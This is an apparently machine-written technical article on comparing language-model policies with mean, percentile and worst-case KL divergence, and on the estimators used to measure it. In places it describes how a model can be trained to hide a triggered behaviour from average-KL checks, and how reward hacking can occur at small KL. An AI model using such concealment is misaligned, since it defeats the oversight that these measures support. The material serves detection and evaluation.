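# Worst-case, percentile and tail-weighted divergence measures for comparing policies

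## Two policies, one average, and what the average leaves out

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible output in each context. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy picks an agent's actions. A language model is also a policy, because it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its context is everything it conditions on, which is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. People who train language models often need to compare two policies, usually the same model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task or on human preferences. The baseline is called the reference policy.

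The standard tool for comparing two policies is KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Many training methods subtract a multiple of it from the reward to penalize the new policy for moving away from the reference. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the usual interpretation of a small value, which is that the new policy has largely kept the reference's capabilities. But the value is normally an average over prompts, so it can be close to zero even when the new policy behaves very differently from the reference on a few of them. Worst-case, percentile and tail-weighted measures are meant to detect these differences.

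### KL divergence on one prompt

Take a prompt with two possible outputs, "yes" and "no". The reference gives each a probability of 1/2. The new policy gives "yes" 7/8 and "no" 1/8. The density ratio of an output is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference, so it is 1.75 for "yes" and 0.25 for "no". KL divergence is the expected logarithm of the density ratio when the outputs come from the new policy:

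KL(new ‖ reference) = 7/8 × ln 1.75 + 1/8 × ln 0.25 = 0.490 − 0.173 = 0.316 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. The sum is never negative, although individual terms can be, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The order of the two policies matters. Drawing outputs from the reference and inverting the ratio gives 0.413 nats for the same example. The two directions can differ by much more. If the new policy stops saying "no" altogether, KL(new ‖ reference) is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, but KL(reference ‖ new) is infinite because the reference still sometimes says "no". Conversely, KL(new ‖ reference) is infinite if the new policy produces an output that the reference never does. When the concern is new behaviour, it makes sense to draw from the new policy, because that is where such behaviour appears. Per-prompt KL therefore means the expected log density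 ratio over whole responses to one prompt, with responses drawn from the new policy unless stated otherwise.

### From tokens to responses to many prompts

A language model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, which gives the chain rule:

per-prompt KL = the expected sum, over positions, of KL(new ‖ reference) for the next token, given the prompt and the tokens before it

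The expectation is taken over beginnings that the new policy generated. This is easy to get wrong, because comparing the two models along stored reference responses is convenient. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports a diagnostic of this kind and notes that it differs from the KL of whole responses, since it misses part of the change in which beginnings the policy reaches. In a made-up example, the reference opens with a certain word 1% of the time and the new policy does so 90% of the time. The two differ by 5 nats over the rest of the response if that word came first, and not at all otherwise. The opening word contributes 3.82 nats. Along the new policy's beginnings, the rest adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 nats, for a total of 8.32. Along the reference's beginnings, it adds 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 nats, for a total of 3.87.

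Mean KL is per-prompt KL averaged over a stated distribution of prompts. It is also a KL divergence in its own right. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, writes it as the divergence between two joint distributions over pairs of a prompt and a response. Both joint distributions use the same prompt probabilities ρ(x), so these cancel in the density ratio:

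ln [ρ(x) π(y|x) / ρ(x) π₀(y|x)] = ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the new policy, π₀ the reference, x the prompt and y the response. Every theorem about KL divergence therefore applies to mean KL. The prompt distribution is part of the quantity, though. Two models have no mean KL as such, only a mean KL on some set of prompts.

### Prompts, positions, outputs

The average divergence between two policies can be small even when they differ greatly on a few prompts, at a few positions within a response, or on a few outputs within one context.

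Training a model to differ from its base model on only a few prompts is not difficult. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes one method. When a training prompt contains a chosen trigger, the model learns to imitate the hidden behaviour. When the prompt contains a wrong trigger or none, the training loss is the KL divergence from the base model, which keeps the change from showing on ordinary prompts. Prompts without a trigger get five times the weight of the others.

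The best evidence about positions comes from *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba. It compares a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, called DAPO and SimpleRL. The team measured the difference at each token with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that never exceeds ln 2. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, more than 83% of positions showed almost no divergence for DAPO, and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The base model solved about 8% of the problems by itself. When SimpleRL chose the token at high-divergence positions, about 38 tokens per response or just under 4%, accuracy rose above 25%, which is SimpleRL's own level. Replacing about 29 of SimpleRL's tokens per response with the base model's choices lowered its accuracy to the base model's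 level. Fine-tuning doesn't always produce such sparse differences, since a version trained to imitate worked solutions differed from the base at far more positions.

A high divergence at one position may not matter, and only the text that follows shows whether it does. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) used high-KL tokens to look for behavioural differences between two models, sampled short continuations from those points, and asked a language model to describe what differed. The descriptions were mostly of low-level differences. The Qwen team found that most of the base tokens it swapped in looked sensible to a reader but still derailed the solution.

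The average can also hide a large change to one output within a single context. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a policy that copies the reference except that, with a small probability α, it gives one particular output whose reference probability is q. If α is much larger than q, the KL is roughly α × ln(α/q). When q is one in a billion and α is one in a thousand, the output becomes a million times more likely, but the approximate KL is only 0.0138 nats (the exact formula gives 0.0128). The KL is small because the density ratio enters only through its logarithm, which is then multiplied by the small α.

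Kwa and colleagues turn this into a theorem about reward. Suppose the scores of the reference's outputs are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. If a policy raises the probability of scoring above t to c/t, its average score goes up by about c however large t is. Its KL from the reference is about c/t times a logarithm that grows more slowly than t, so it shrinks to zero as t grows. Policies can therefore have arbitrarily high average scores at arbitrarily small KL, and nothing ensures that the score still tracks quality. With light tails, a small KL does limit the gain. The two reward models they tested (models that score outputs as a stand-in for human raters) looked mostly light-tailed. KL also increases when a policy favors rare outputs, though not in proportion to the density ratio. The best-scoring string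 their search found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the reference, so using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL and raise the average reward by about 0.026.

How often training lifts rare outputs depends on the method. At the positions where the Qwen team saw high divergence, the trained model's most likely token was already among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. *Rebellious Student* (2026) used 30 hard mathematics prompts to study a training method built for exploration. That method moved tokens with a base probability below one in a thousand into first place more than ten times as often as the methods it was compared with.

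### Best-of-n as a yardstick

A divergence in nats means little by itself, but best-of-n sampling provides a scale for it. This method draws n outputs from the reference policy, scores them and keeps the best. With n = 1 it is the same as the reference policy, and a larger n selects more strongly for high scores.

To get the KL, replace each output by its score quantile u, the share of reference outputs that score no higher. If there are no ties, u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference. The largest of n uniform draws has density n·u^(n−1), and this is also the density ratio. Its expected logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) × E[ln u], and E[ln u] under the new density is −1/n. Hence

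KL(best-of-n ‖ reference) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.40 for n = 10, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

Much of the literature took this formula to be exact in general. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, and the yes/no example above shows why. The new policy there is best-of-3 with "yes" as the better answer, since it returns "no" only if all three draws are "no", which has probability 1/8. The true KL was 0.316 nats, but the formula gives 0.432. As n grows, the true value approaches ln 2 while the formula grows without limit. The gap arises because outputs repeat, and once the best output has been drawn, further draws don't change the result. If no single output has a reference probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so the formula is accurate when n²δ is far below 1. It is poor for prompts with one obvious answer. When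 a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model was asked "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n of about 20.

According to Mroueh, equality holds when there are infinitely many possible outputs, no two share a score, and the cumulative distribution of the score is continuous and strictly increasing. No model with a length limit meets these conditions exactly, but long free-form answers come close, unlike multiple-choice answers. Mroueh also bounds the KL in the reverse direction by n − 1 − ln n. At n = 1,000 that is about 992 nats, against 5.91 in the forward direction, because best-of-1,000 almost never gives the mediocre outputs that the reference mostly produces.

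### Policies A and B

Assume the ideal conditions for equality and a long list of prompts.

Policy B is identical to the reference policy on 99.9% of prompts and uses best-of-1,000 sampling on the other 0.1%. Its per-prompt KL is therefore 0 on the first group and 5.91 nats on the second, which gives a mean of 0.0059 nats.

Policy A applies the same slight shift to every prompt. Its density ratio is again n·u^(n−1), with n about 1.117, the value at which ln n − (n − 1)/n equals B's mean. A sample count must be a whole number, but the formula is valid for any real n of at least 1, and Beirami and colleagues use the same extension. To sample from A, one can draw an output from the reference, keep it with probability u^0.117, and otherwise draw again.

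| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which it differs from the reference | all | 0.1% |
| Per-prompt KL on those prompts | 0.0059 nats | 5.91 nats |
| Mean KL over all prompts | 0.0059 nats | 0.0059 nats |
| Chance, on those prompts, of an output from the reference's top 1% by score | 1.12% | 99.996% |
| Chance, on those prompts, of beating a fresh reference output | 52.8% | 99.9% |

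A user of policy A would need a great many conversations to notice any difference from the reference. A user of policy B who entered one of the special prompts would see a kind of output that the reference gives at most once in a hundred tries. This is odd but harmless if the score measures helpfulness, but B is the policy to worry about if the score measures how well a response serves some hidden purpose. Both policies have the same mean KL, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

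### What the mean does establish

The mean does say something about the tail. Per-prompt KL is never negative, so if a share s of prompts has a KL of at least t, those prompts alone contribute at least s × t to the mean. Rearranged, this is Markov's inequality:

share of prompts with KL of at least t ≤ mean KL / t

With a mean KL of 0.0059 nats, at most 5.9% of prompts can have a KL of 0.1 nats or more, at most 0.59% can reach 1 nat, and at most 0.1% can reach 5.91 nats. Policy A never comes near that last limit, but Policy B reaches it exactly, so tightening the inequality requires knowing more than the mean. The inequality limits how many prompts can have a high KL, but no function of the mean alone can bound the maximum. For example, a policy would have the same mean KL if it always answered 4.4 prompts in a million with the improbable string from the reward-model search, at 1,340 nats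 each, with zero KL on the rest.

The mean KL also limits how much average performance can change. *TMS* (2026), a paper on supervised fine-tuning, proves that if every response gets a score between 0 and 1, the expected score over a prompt distribution changes by at most the average of √(2 × per-prompt KL). The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which allows a tighter bound with √(KL/2) instead. At a mean KL of 0.0059, the tighter bound limits the change to 5.4 percentage points for any such score. The actual maximum is about 4.1 points for policy A and 0.1 for policy B, because B cannot change the score on the other 99.9% of prompts. B is therefore the safer policy for someone who cares about the average score.

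The mean also has practical advantages. The chain rule splits it into a sum over tokens, and it is also a sum over groups of prompts, each weighted by its share, so a developer can trace where the total comes from, which quantiles don't allow in the same way. Estimating the mean takes comparatively little compute. A developer samples responses from the new policy, computes their log-probabilities under both models, and averages the differences. One response per prompt is enough for an unbiased estimate of the mean, even if it gives a poor estimate of that prompt's KL.

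Mean KL may even help predict how a policy changes on prompts outside the measured set. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned models on a new task and measured how much performance they lost on unrelated benchmarks. Mean KL on the new task's prompts, in the reference-to-new direction, predicted this loss with an R² of 0.96 in a toy image-classification problem and 0.71 for language models. If this held generally, forgetting could be estimated without data from the old tasks. Later papers found a less consistent relationship. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, with some reversals. Of two versions of a small Llama model trained on the MMLU question set, the one with the higher KL (48 versus 39) lost fewer points on other tasks (29 versus 35). *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains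 Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six data points for each combination of model and task. Mean KL seems to be a useful but imprecise predictor of forgetting. All three papers also measured forgetting as a drop in benchmark averages, and a policy that changed its answer to one benchmark question in a thousand would move such an average by at most a tenth of a point.

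## Choosing the prompts and contexts to measure on

Like the mean, a maximum, a quantile or any other summary of per-prompt KL belongs to a particular set of prompts. Policies A and B show how much the choice matters. Policy A's per-prompt KL is 0.0059 nats on every prompt, so its results are the same on any set. Policy B's results, in nats, are not:

| Prompt set | Mean KL of B | 99th percentile of B | Maximum of B |
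|---|---|---|---|
| Real use, with 0.1% special prompts | 0.0059 | 0 | 5.91 |
| Encyclopedia text, with no special prompts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difficult prompts, 10% of them special | 0.59 | 5.91 | 5.91 |

The 99th percentile of per-prompt KL is the value that 99% of prompts fall at or below. On encyclopedia text, policy B looks identical to the reference and policy A seems to have changed more. On the difficult prompts, B's mean KL is a hundred times A's.

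The maximum depends only on which prompts are in the set. The mean and the quantiles also depend on how often each prompt occurs, so anyone who reports them has to specify those frequencies as well as the prompts themselves.

### What each kind of set is good for

Measuring on training prompts shows how far fine-tuning moved the policy on the task it was meant to change. These prompts are convenient because the developer already has them, but the results can be misleading even for that task. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) describes a model that had fitted noisy training labels. A later update mostly erased this memorized noise. It raised the model's loss on the old training data by 1.99, which looks like severe forgetting, but lowered its loss on the deployment distribution.

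A sample of real use shows what users will encounter and how often, so its percentages are the easiest to interpret. But it can miss rare prompts: a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none of B's special prompts. Estimating a high quantile also takes far more prompts than estimating a mean.

Using a public corpus lets research groups repeat each other's measurements and compare results. Public corpora are common in work on quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights in fewer bits. *Shifter Quantization* (2026) uses WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, because the popular program llama.cpp has a standard procedure for it. The comparison covers 147,900 next-token predictions from 580 contexts, with the original 16-bit model as the reference. This is a fair way to test which of two compression methods distorts a model less on that text, but users may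 send different kinds of text.

Prompts written to be difficult are useful for finding out whether any large divergence exists, and an automated search for the worst prompt extends this approach. The share of such prompts with a high KL mostly reflects how they were written, so a quantile over them means little for other prompts.

Long agent transcripts, in which a model works through a task with tools, can be used to check whether two policies stay close after many steps. Replaying a recorded transcript is convenient, but its tool outputs result from the recorded actions. If the new policy would have run a different command at step 3, it would not have reached the recorded contexts from step 4 onwards. Running the policy in a live environment avoids this problem, but costs more and produces different contexts on each run.

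### Who writes the context

The contexts depend on both the prompts and the source of the partial response that follows each one, which can be the new policy, the reference or existing text. *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) uses existing text. It gives the full-precision and 4-bit versions of each model the same real protein sequences and compares their predictions at each position. This is called teacher forcing, and corpus measurements like the WikiText-2 one work the same way. The result is easy to repeat, but neither model has to continue from its own mistakes.

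Consider a made-up prompt where a response can open with one of three words:

| Opening word | Probability under the reference | Probability under the new policy | KL(new ‖ reference) for the second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" | 79.99% | 79.99% | 0 nats |
| "Perhaps" | 20% | 0.01% | 3 nats |
| "Warning" | 0.01% | 20% | 5 nats |

The average KL at the second word is 1.00 nats when the new policy writes the openings and 0.60 nats when the reference does. The sample maximum also changes. In 500 responses from the reference, there is a 95% chance that "Warning" never appears, in which case the largest KL observed at the second word is 3 nats. "Perhaps" is equally likely to be missing from 500 responses from the new policy. Both procedures detect the change in openings, which contributes 1.52 nats at the first word, but neither tests the behaviour that follows an opening the sampled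 policy almost never writes.

A developer concerned about new behaviour in deployment should sample contexts from the new policy. Contexts from the old (reference) policy are relevant when the developer wants to preserve old behaviour, or when the new policy will continue conversations the old one started. Sampling half the responses from each policy covers both cases, because any context that either policy reaches with probability p then has a probability of at least p/2 in the test.

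Some theorems also require a particular writer. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, bound how much a model's average score on an old task can change after further training:

change in average score ≤ B × √(H/2 × D)

Here B is the largest difference in score between two responses to the same prompt, and H is the maximum response length in tokens. D is the average per-token KL(old ‖ new), measured on the old task's prompts along responses that the old policy wrote. The proof combines the chain rule with Pinsker's inequality. By the same argument, KL(new ‖ old) also gives a valid bound if it is measured along the new policy's responses, but not if it is measured along the old policy's. With responses of up to 1,000 tokens, D must be at most 0.00002 nats for the bound to limit the change to a tenth of B, and at 0.002 nats the bound no longer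 rules out any possible change.

### Carrying a result to another prompt distribution

Suppose the test set contains prompt x with probability q(x), but the developer cares about a distribution p(x). Each prompt then gets a weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and

mean KL under p = average over test prompts of w(x) × per-prompt KL

To get a quantile, we sort the prompts from lowest to highest KL and add up their weights in that order. The quantile is the KL of the prompt at which the running total reaches the desired share of the total weight.

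Reweighting converts Policy B's results on the difficult prompts to real use. Special prompts get a weight of 0.1%/10% = 0.01, and ordinary ones get 99.9%/90% = 1.11. The mean becomes 10% × 0.01 × 5.91 = 0.0059 nats. Ordinary prompts now hold 99.9% of the weight, so the 99th percentile drops from 5.91 to 0. Both figures match the table's row for real use. The maximum stays at 5.91 because reweighting can't change it unless some weight is zero.

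In practice nobody knows p(x) for individual prompts. Developers can estimate the shares of broad groups, such as coding or casual chat, and weight by those. This is easiest if they sampled by group. The weighting assumes that the coding prompts in the test set resemble those in real use.

Large weights make the result fragile. Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts from real use, one of which is special, and wants to estimate the mean for a population where 10% are special. That one prompt gets a weight of 100 and supplies the entire estimate of 0.59 nats. The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which falls from 1,000 to about 92 here. Even 92 overstates how much data supports the estimate, since every other prompt contributes zero.

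If the test set lacks a kind of prompt, q(x) is zero there and reweighting can't correct for it. Any reweighting of the encyclopedia text still gives B a mean of zero. Quantiles can still be bounded if the gap is small. If the test set covers 99.5% of real use, then even if the KL on the missing 0.5% is infinite, the 99th percentile in real use is at most the 99.5th percentile of the covered part (0.99/0.995 ≈ 0.995). The mean and the maximum can't be bounded this way, because the missing prompts could have any KL.

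The same problem affects contexts. Reweighting the reference's openings to match the new policy's requires giving "Warning" a weight of 2,000, but 95% of samples of 500 openings contain no "Warning". The weights multiply across tokens in longer responses, so sampling directly from the new policy is usually better.

### RL's Razor: can new-task prompts stand in for old ones?

Reweighting can't make up for prompts that developers don't have. Developers who worry about forgetting can't collect prompts for all of a model's existing abilities, because there are too many to list. For this reason, Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task instead.

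They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning on worked answers, and others used reinforcement learning with a reward only for success and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks. Both R² values given earlier come from fitting quadratic curves.

The toy image-classification problem allowed a more thorough test. A small network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits by parity, with any even digit counting as correct for an even image, and was then fine-tuned on the digits alone. Because many different labelings are equally correct, runs could reach the same accuracy at very different KL. Across roughly 500 runs per method, including intermediate checkpoints, reinforcement learning and two arbitrary supervised labelings all fell on the same curve of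 forgetting against KL. KL in the new-to-reference direction predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93 against 0.96, while measures of how far the weights had moved reached 0.58 at most. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the labels that give perfect accuracy at the lowest possible KL, and a network trained on them forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. This is the best evidence that the relationship is more than a correlation, although it comes only from the toy problem. They offer no mechanism and leave open whether the pattern holds for frontier models.

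Luo and colleagues dispute the choice of prompts, arguing that new-task KL can stand in for old-task KL only if the two tasks are similar. They trained vision-language models on five dissimilar tasks in sequence and found that reinforcement learning did cause forgetting. With GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.3% when tested on each task right after training on it, and 48.5% at the end of the sequence. Supervised fine-tuning lost about twice as much, which agrees with *RL's Razor*. Adding a KL penalty on the current task's prompts raised GRPO's final average to 52.2%, but they report no consistent gain across model sizes. Their own method, which restrains the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, finished at 67.3% and had a much lower KL on old-task prompts than the strongest competing algorithm. I read this as evidence against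 new-task KL as a training penalty more than as a predictor, since a quantity can predict forgetting even if penalizing it does little to prevent forgetting.

Attempts at replication point to a narrower use of new-task KL. In *Retaining by Doing*, supervised fine-tuning of a small Llama model produced a KL of 61 nats in the instruction-following run and 1,255 in the arithmetic-puzzle run, each measured on that run's own task, but the losses on other tasks were similar, at 26 and 24 points. A threshold in nats from one prompt set therefore doesn't transfer to another. The correlations in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* ranged from −0.55 to +0.54. With so few data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to differ from zero at the usual 5% level, so these results neither confirm nor refute a relationship between new-task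 KL and losses on other tasks. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the relationship holds, but only for policies that are equally successful at the new task. That restriction seems sensible, and new-task KL has the most support as a way to compare runs on one task from one starting model.

Another option is to approximate the old prompts. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) prompted a small Llama chat model with only the marker that begins a text, and it generated passages resembling its pretraining data. They then trained the model to write Verilog, a hardware description language, while penalizing KL on those passages. The penalty removed almost all of the forgetting on three knowledge and science benchmarks, and public pretraining text from another project worked equally well. Such generated text could also serve as a test set for old abilities, but it would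 contain few rare prompts, so it could easily miss a policy like B.

### Encyclopedia text against long, varied inputs

Tests of compressed models compare prompt sets more directly, though the evidence is thinner. *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, a methods post on the localbench blog, reports that most KL figures for compressed models come from Wikipedia text in contexts of about 2,048 tokens, where a common 4-bit format typically scores 0.01 to 0.03. The blog's own set has about 250,000 tokens of code, chat, tool calls, science questions, non-Latin scripts and documents of up to 30,000 tokens, and yields higher values for the same format. The two sets differ in length, subject and formatting, so the comparison can't show which of these is responsible. The blog also estimates KL from each model's 40 most likely tokens, which may account for some of the difference.

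*RSQ* (2025) varies only the context length, reporting WikiText perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, for three models at 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens. Longer contexts generally lowered perplexity, but the gaps between compression methods stayed about the same. This suggests that changing the context length may change the values without changing the ranking of methods. However, perplexity isn't a divergence, and two models can have the same perplexity while making different predictions. A KL value measured on encyclopedia text is also a poor guide to the value on code or long documents.

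### What to fix before measuring

A developer who picks the prompts after seeing results could report any row of policy B's table. It's therefore worth writing these things down first:

- the exact versions of both policies, with their system prompts, chat formatting and sampling temperature
- where the prompts come from, the dates they cover, how many there are, and the rules for filtering and removing duplicates
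- the population the prompts stand for, any weights, and the kinds of prompt known to be missing
- who writes the responses, the length limit, and whether an agent's environment is live or replayed
- the direction of the KL and the token positions that count
- the summary to report, such as the mean or a particular quantile

A complete result for policy B might read: "The 99.95th percentile of KL(B ‖ reference) was 5.91 nats across 20,000 prompts drawn at random from June's conversations, with responses of up to 1,000 tokens sampled from B at temperature 1."

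## Measuring the divergence on one prompt, and the noise in it

Computing a percentile of per-prompt KL over 20,000 prompts takes 20,000 KL values, and each has to be estimated because nobody can sum over all possible responses to a prompt. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are 22.5 billion possible responses of just two tokens. The quality of each estimate depends mostly on whether the developer can see every next-token probability, only those of the most likely few tokens, only that of the sampled token, or only the text.

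### With all next-token probabilities

A developer with both models' weights can estimate the KL on one prompt by sampling a response from the new policy and running both models over it. At each position, the developer computes the next-token KL exactly by summing over the vocabulary, then adds these values along the response. By the chain rule, this estimate is correct on average, and averaging over several responses makes it less noisy.

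A simpler method takes the log density ratio of the whole sampled response and ignores the tokens that weren't sampled. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) prove in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the exact sums are never noisier than this. The exact sums remove the randomness in which token came next, leaving only the randomness in which beginnings the policy reached. They also can't be negative, unlike the log density ratio of a single response.

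The test case was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive movie reviews, with 512 prompts and 4,000 responses to each. Both methods gave a KL of 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 nats for the simple method and 0.11 for the exact sums, so the simple method needs roughly twice as many responses to be as precise. If these figures describe the average over all 512 prompts, the standard deviation for a single prompt is about √512 times larger, or 2.5 nats even with exact sums, which is too large for ranking prompts.

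The exact sums take little extra time, because a model computes all the probabilities anyway. Storage is more of a problem, because with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, the probabilities for one 1,000-token response take up about 0.6 gigabytes per model. The developer can avoid storing them by computing each position's KL immediately and keeping only the result, but that requires access to both models at once.

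### With the top k tokens

Some systems report only the k most likely tokens. The developer can then list the tokens whose probabilities are known for both policies and merge all the others into one bin. The result is a lower bound on the KL at that position, by the log-sum inequality:

Σ aᵢ ln(aᵢ/bᵢ) ≥ a ln(a/b)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the probabilities of the unlisted tokens under the new policy and the reference, and a and b are their totals. The left side is what these tokens contribute to the exact KL, and the right side is what the bin contributes. The left side exceeds the right by a times the KL between the two policies' distributions over unlisted tokens, which can't be negative.

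Leaving out the bin doesn't give a lower bound, and the result can be negative. Suppose the listed tokens have a total probability of 99% under the reference and 90% under the new policy, with the same relative probabilities under both. They contribute 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) = −0.086 nats. The bin contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01) = 0.230 nats, which brings the total to 0.144 nats.

The bin can hide the kind of change that a tail measure is meant to detect. Suppose both policies give the listed tokens the same probabilities and leave 2% for the rest, but the new policy gives half of that 2% to one token that has a reference probability of one in a million. The exact KL is 0.085 nats, but the lower bound computed with the bin is zero. Listing the new policy's top tokens instead of the reference's makes it less likely that such a change is missed, since a token with a probability of 1% often ranks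 high enough to be listed.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) removes the bias by adding a random term to the top-k sum. The method draws one token z from a distribution μ that covers all unlisted tokens. If z is unlisted, the method adds the log density ratio of z, multiplied by z's probability under the new policy and divided by μ(z). On average, this term equals the missing part of the sum. In the last example, with the new policy as μ, 98% of draws add nothing, 1% add 9.21 nats and 1% subtract 0.69. The average is the correct 0.085, but the standard deviation is 0.92. The binned bound is stable but misses the change every time.

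Both methods require that the developer can get the reference's probability for any chosen token, or at least for the tokens on the list. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) uses top-k and two-way approximations during training to save the memory that full distributions would require. Splitting the vocabulary into two bins, the sampled token and all other tokens, also gives a lower bound on the KL.

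### With the sampled token only: k1, k2 and k3

Often the developer has only the probability that each policy gave to the sampled output. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, describes three estimators for this case. With ρ as the density ratio of the sampled output, they are:

k1 = ln ρ

k2 = (ln ρ)² / 2

k3 = 1/ρ − 1 + ln ρ

In the earlier yes/no example, the new policy says "yes" with probability 7/8 and the reference with probability 1/2. The true KL is 0.316 nats, and a single sample gives:

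| Estimator | Value for "yes" | Value for "no" | Mean | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.560 | −1.386 | 0.316 | 0 | 0.644 |
| k2 | 0.157 | 0.961 | 0.257 | −0.059 | 0.266 |
| k3 | 0.131 | 1.614 | 0.316 | 0 | 0.490 |

k1 is the definition of KL applied to one sample, so it's unbiased but can be negative. k2 is never negative. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives its mean as half the variance of ln ρ plus half the squared KL, which here is 0.207 + 0.050 = 0.257. k3 starts from k1 and adds 1/ρ − 1. Under the new policy 1/ρ averages to 1, because multiplying each output's new probability by 1/ρ gives its reference probability, and those sum to 1. The addition therefore leaves the mean unchanged. It also cancels some of the noise, because 1/ρ is high when ln ρ is low. k3 can't be negative because ln x never exceeds x − 1.

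The advantage of k3 over k1 is greatest when the policies are close. Schulman compared two normal distributions with a KL of 0.005 and found that the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for k2 and k3. An estimate with a 10% standard error would take 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. At a KL of 0.5, the standard deviation was twice the true value for k1 and 1.7 times for k3. The bias of k2 was 0.2% at the smaller KL and 25% at the larger. Schulman concluded that k3 appears strictly better than k2.

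For distant policies, k3 can be much worse than k1. Suppose the reference answers "no" half the time and the new policy answers "no" once in a million times. The KL is about 0.693 nats. Nearly every sample from the new policy is a "yes", for which k1 gives 0.693 and k3 gives only 0.193. The missing half nat comes from the rare "no" samples, for which k3 is about 500,000. Amini and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they applied k3 to whole responses. It gave 6.28 nats instead of 6.76, with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute the bias to numerical instability. The shortfall of 0.48 also means that 1/ρ averaged 0.52 instead of 1. This would happen if about half of the reference's probability lay on responses that the new policy almost never writes, which is plausible for a model trained to stop writing negative reviews.

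Policy A's per-prompt KL is 0.0059 nats. An estimate from one response has a standard deviation of 0.105 nats with k1 and 0.018 with k3, so reaching a 10% standard error takes about 31,000 responses with k1 and about 1,000 with k3. On policy B's special prompts, where the true KL is 5.91 nats, k1 has a standard deviation of 1.0, so one response is enough to notice the prompt. But k3 has infinite variance there, and its average over 1,000 responses will typically be near 4.9 nats. Applying k3 to each token and summing usually helps, because single tokens tend to have less extreme density ratios than whole responses.

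The samples must also come from the right policy. The k3 estimate is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the policy whose probabilities are used as the sampling distribution, according to *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, PyTorch's documentation of a function that computes k3. On other text, k3 is still positive but does not estimate the KL in either direction. In the yes/no example, k3 averages 0.872 nats on outputs stored from the reference, while the true KL values in the two directions are 0.316 and 0.413. The same problem arises if the developer samples at one temperature and computes the probabilities at another.

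An estimator that measures KL accurately can still fail as a training penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares subtracting k1 or k3 from the reward with adding it to the loss and differentiating it, when training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics. Only k1 in the reward gives an unbiased gradient, and training with it was stable. With k1 in the loss, the penalty's gradient averages to zero, so it adds only noise, and training was unstable. Training collapsed with k3 in the reward but was stable with k3 in the loss, which GRPO uses, even though that gradient is biased. Amini and colleagues found that better estimates also help in training. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL, 76% were trained with exact sums. A KL penalty in the training code therefore doesn't show that the final KL is small, and the developer still has to measure it.

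### With samples alone

If a provider releases only text, the developer can compare the two sets of responses but can't compute density ratios. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on how large a divergence such a comparison can establish. Suppose a method produces a lower bound on KL(new ‖ reference) from N reference samples, and the bound is correct with probability at least 1 − δ for any pair of distributions. Then the bound is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ. This holds even if the developer knows the new policy's probabilities exactly.

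The proof constructs a second reference that is hard to tell apart from the real one. It samples from the real reference with probability 1 − 1/N and from the new policy with probability 1/N. Every output then has at least 1/N of its probability under the new policy, so no density ratio exceeds N, and the new policy's KL from this mixture is at most ln N. With probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4 for N ≥ 2, all N samples from the mixture come from the real reference and are distributed exactly like real reference samples. A method that reports more than ln N on real samples would therefore do so at least a quarter as often on the mixture, where that answer is wrong, which is why δ becomes 4δ.

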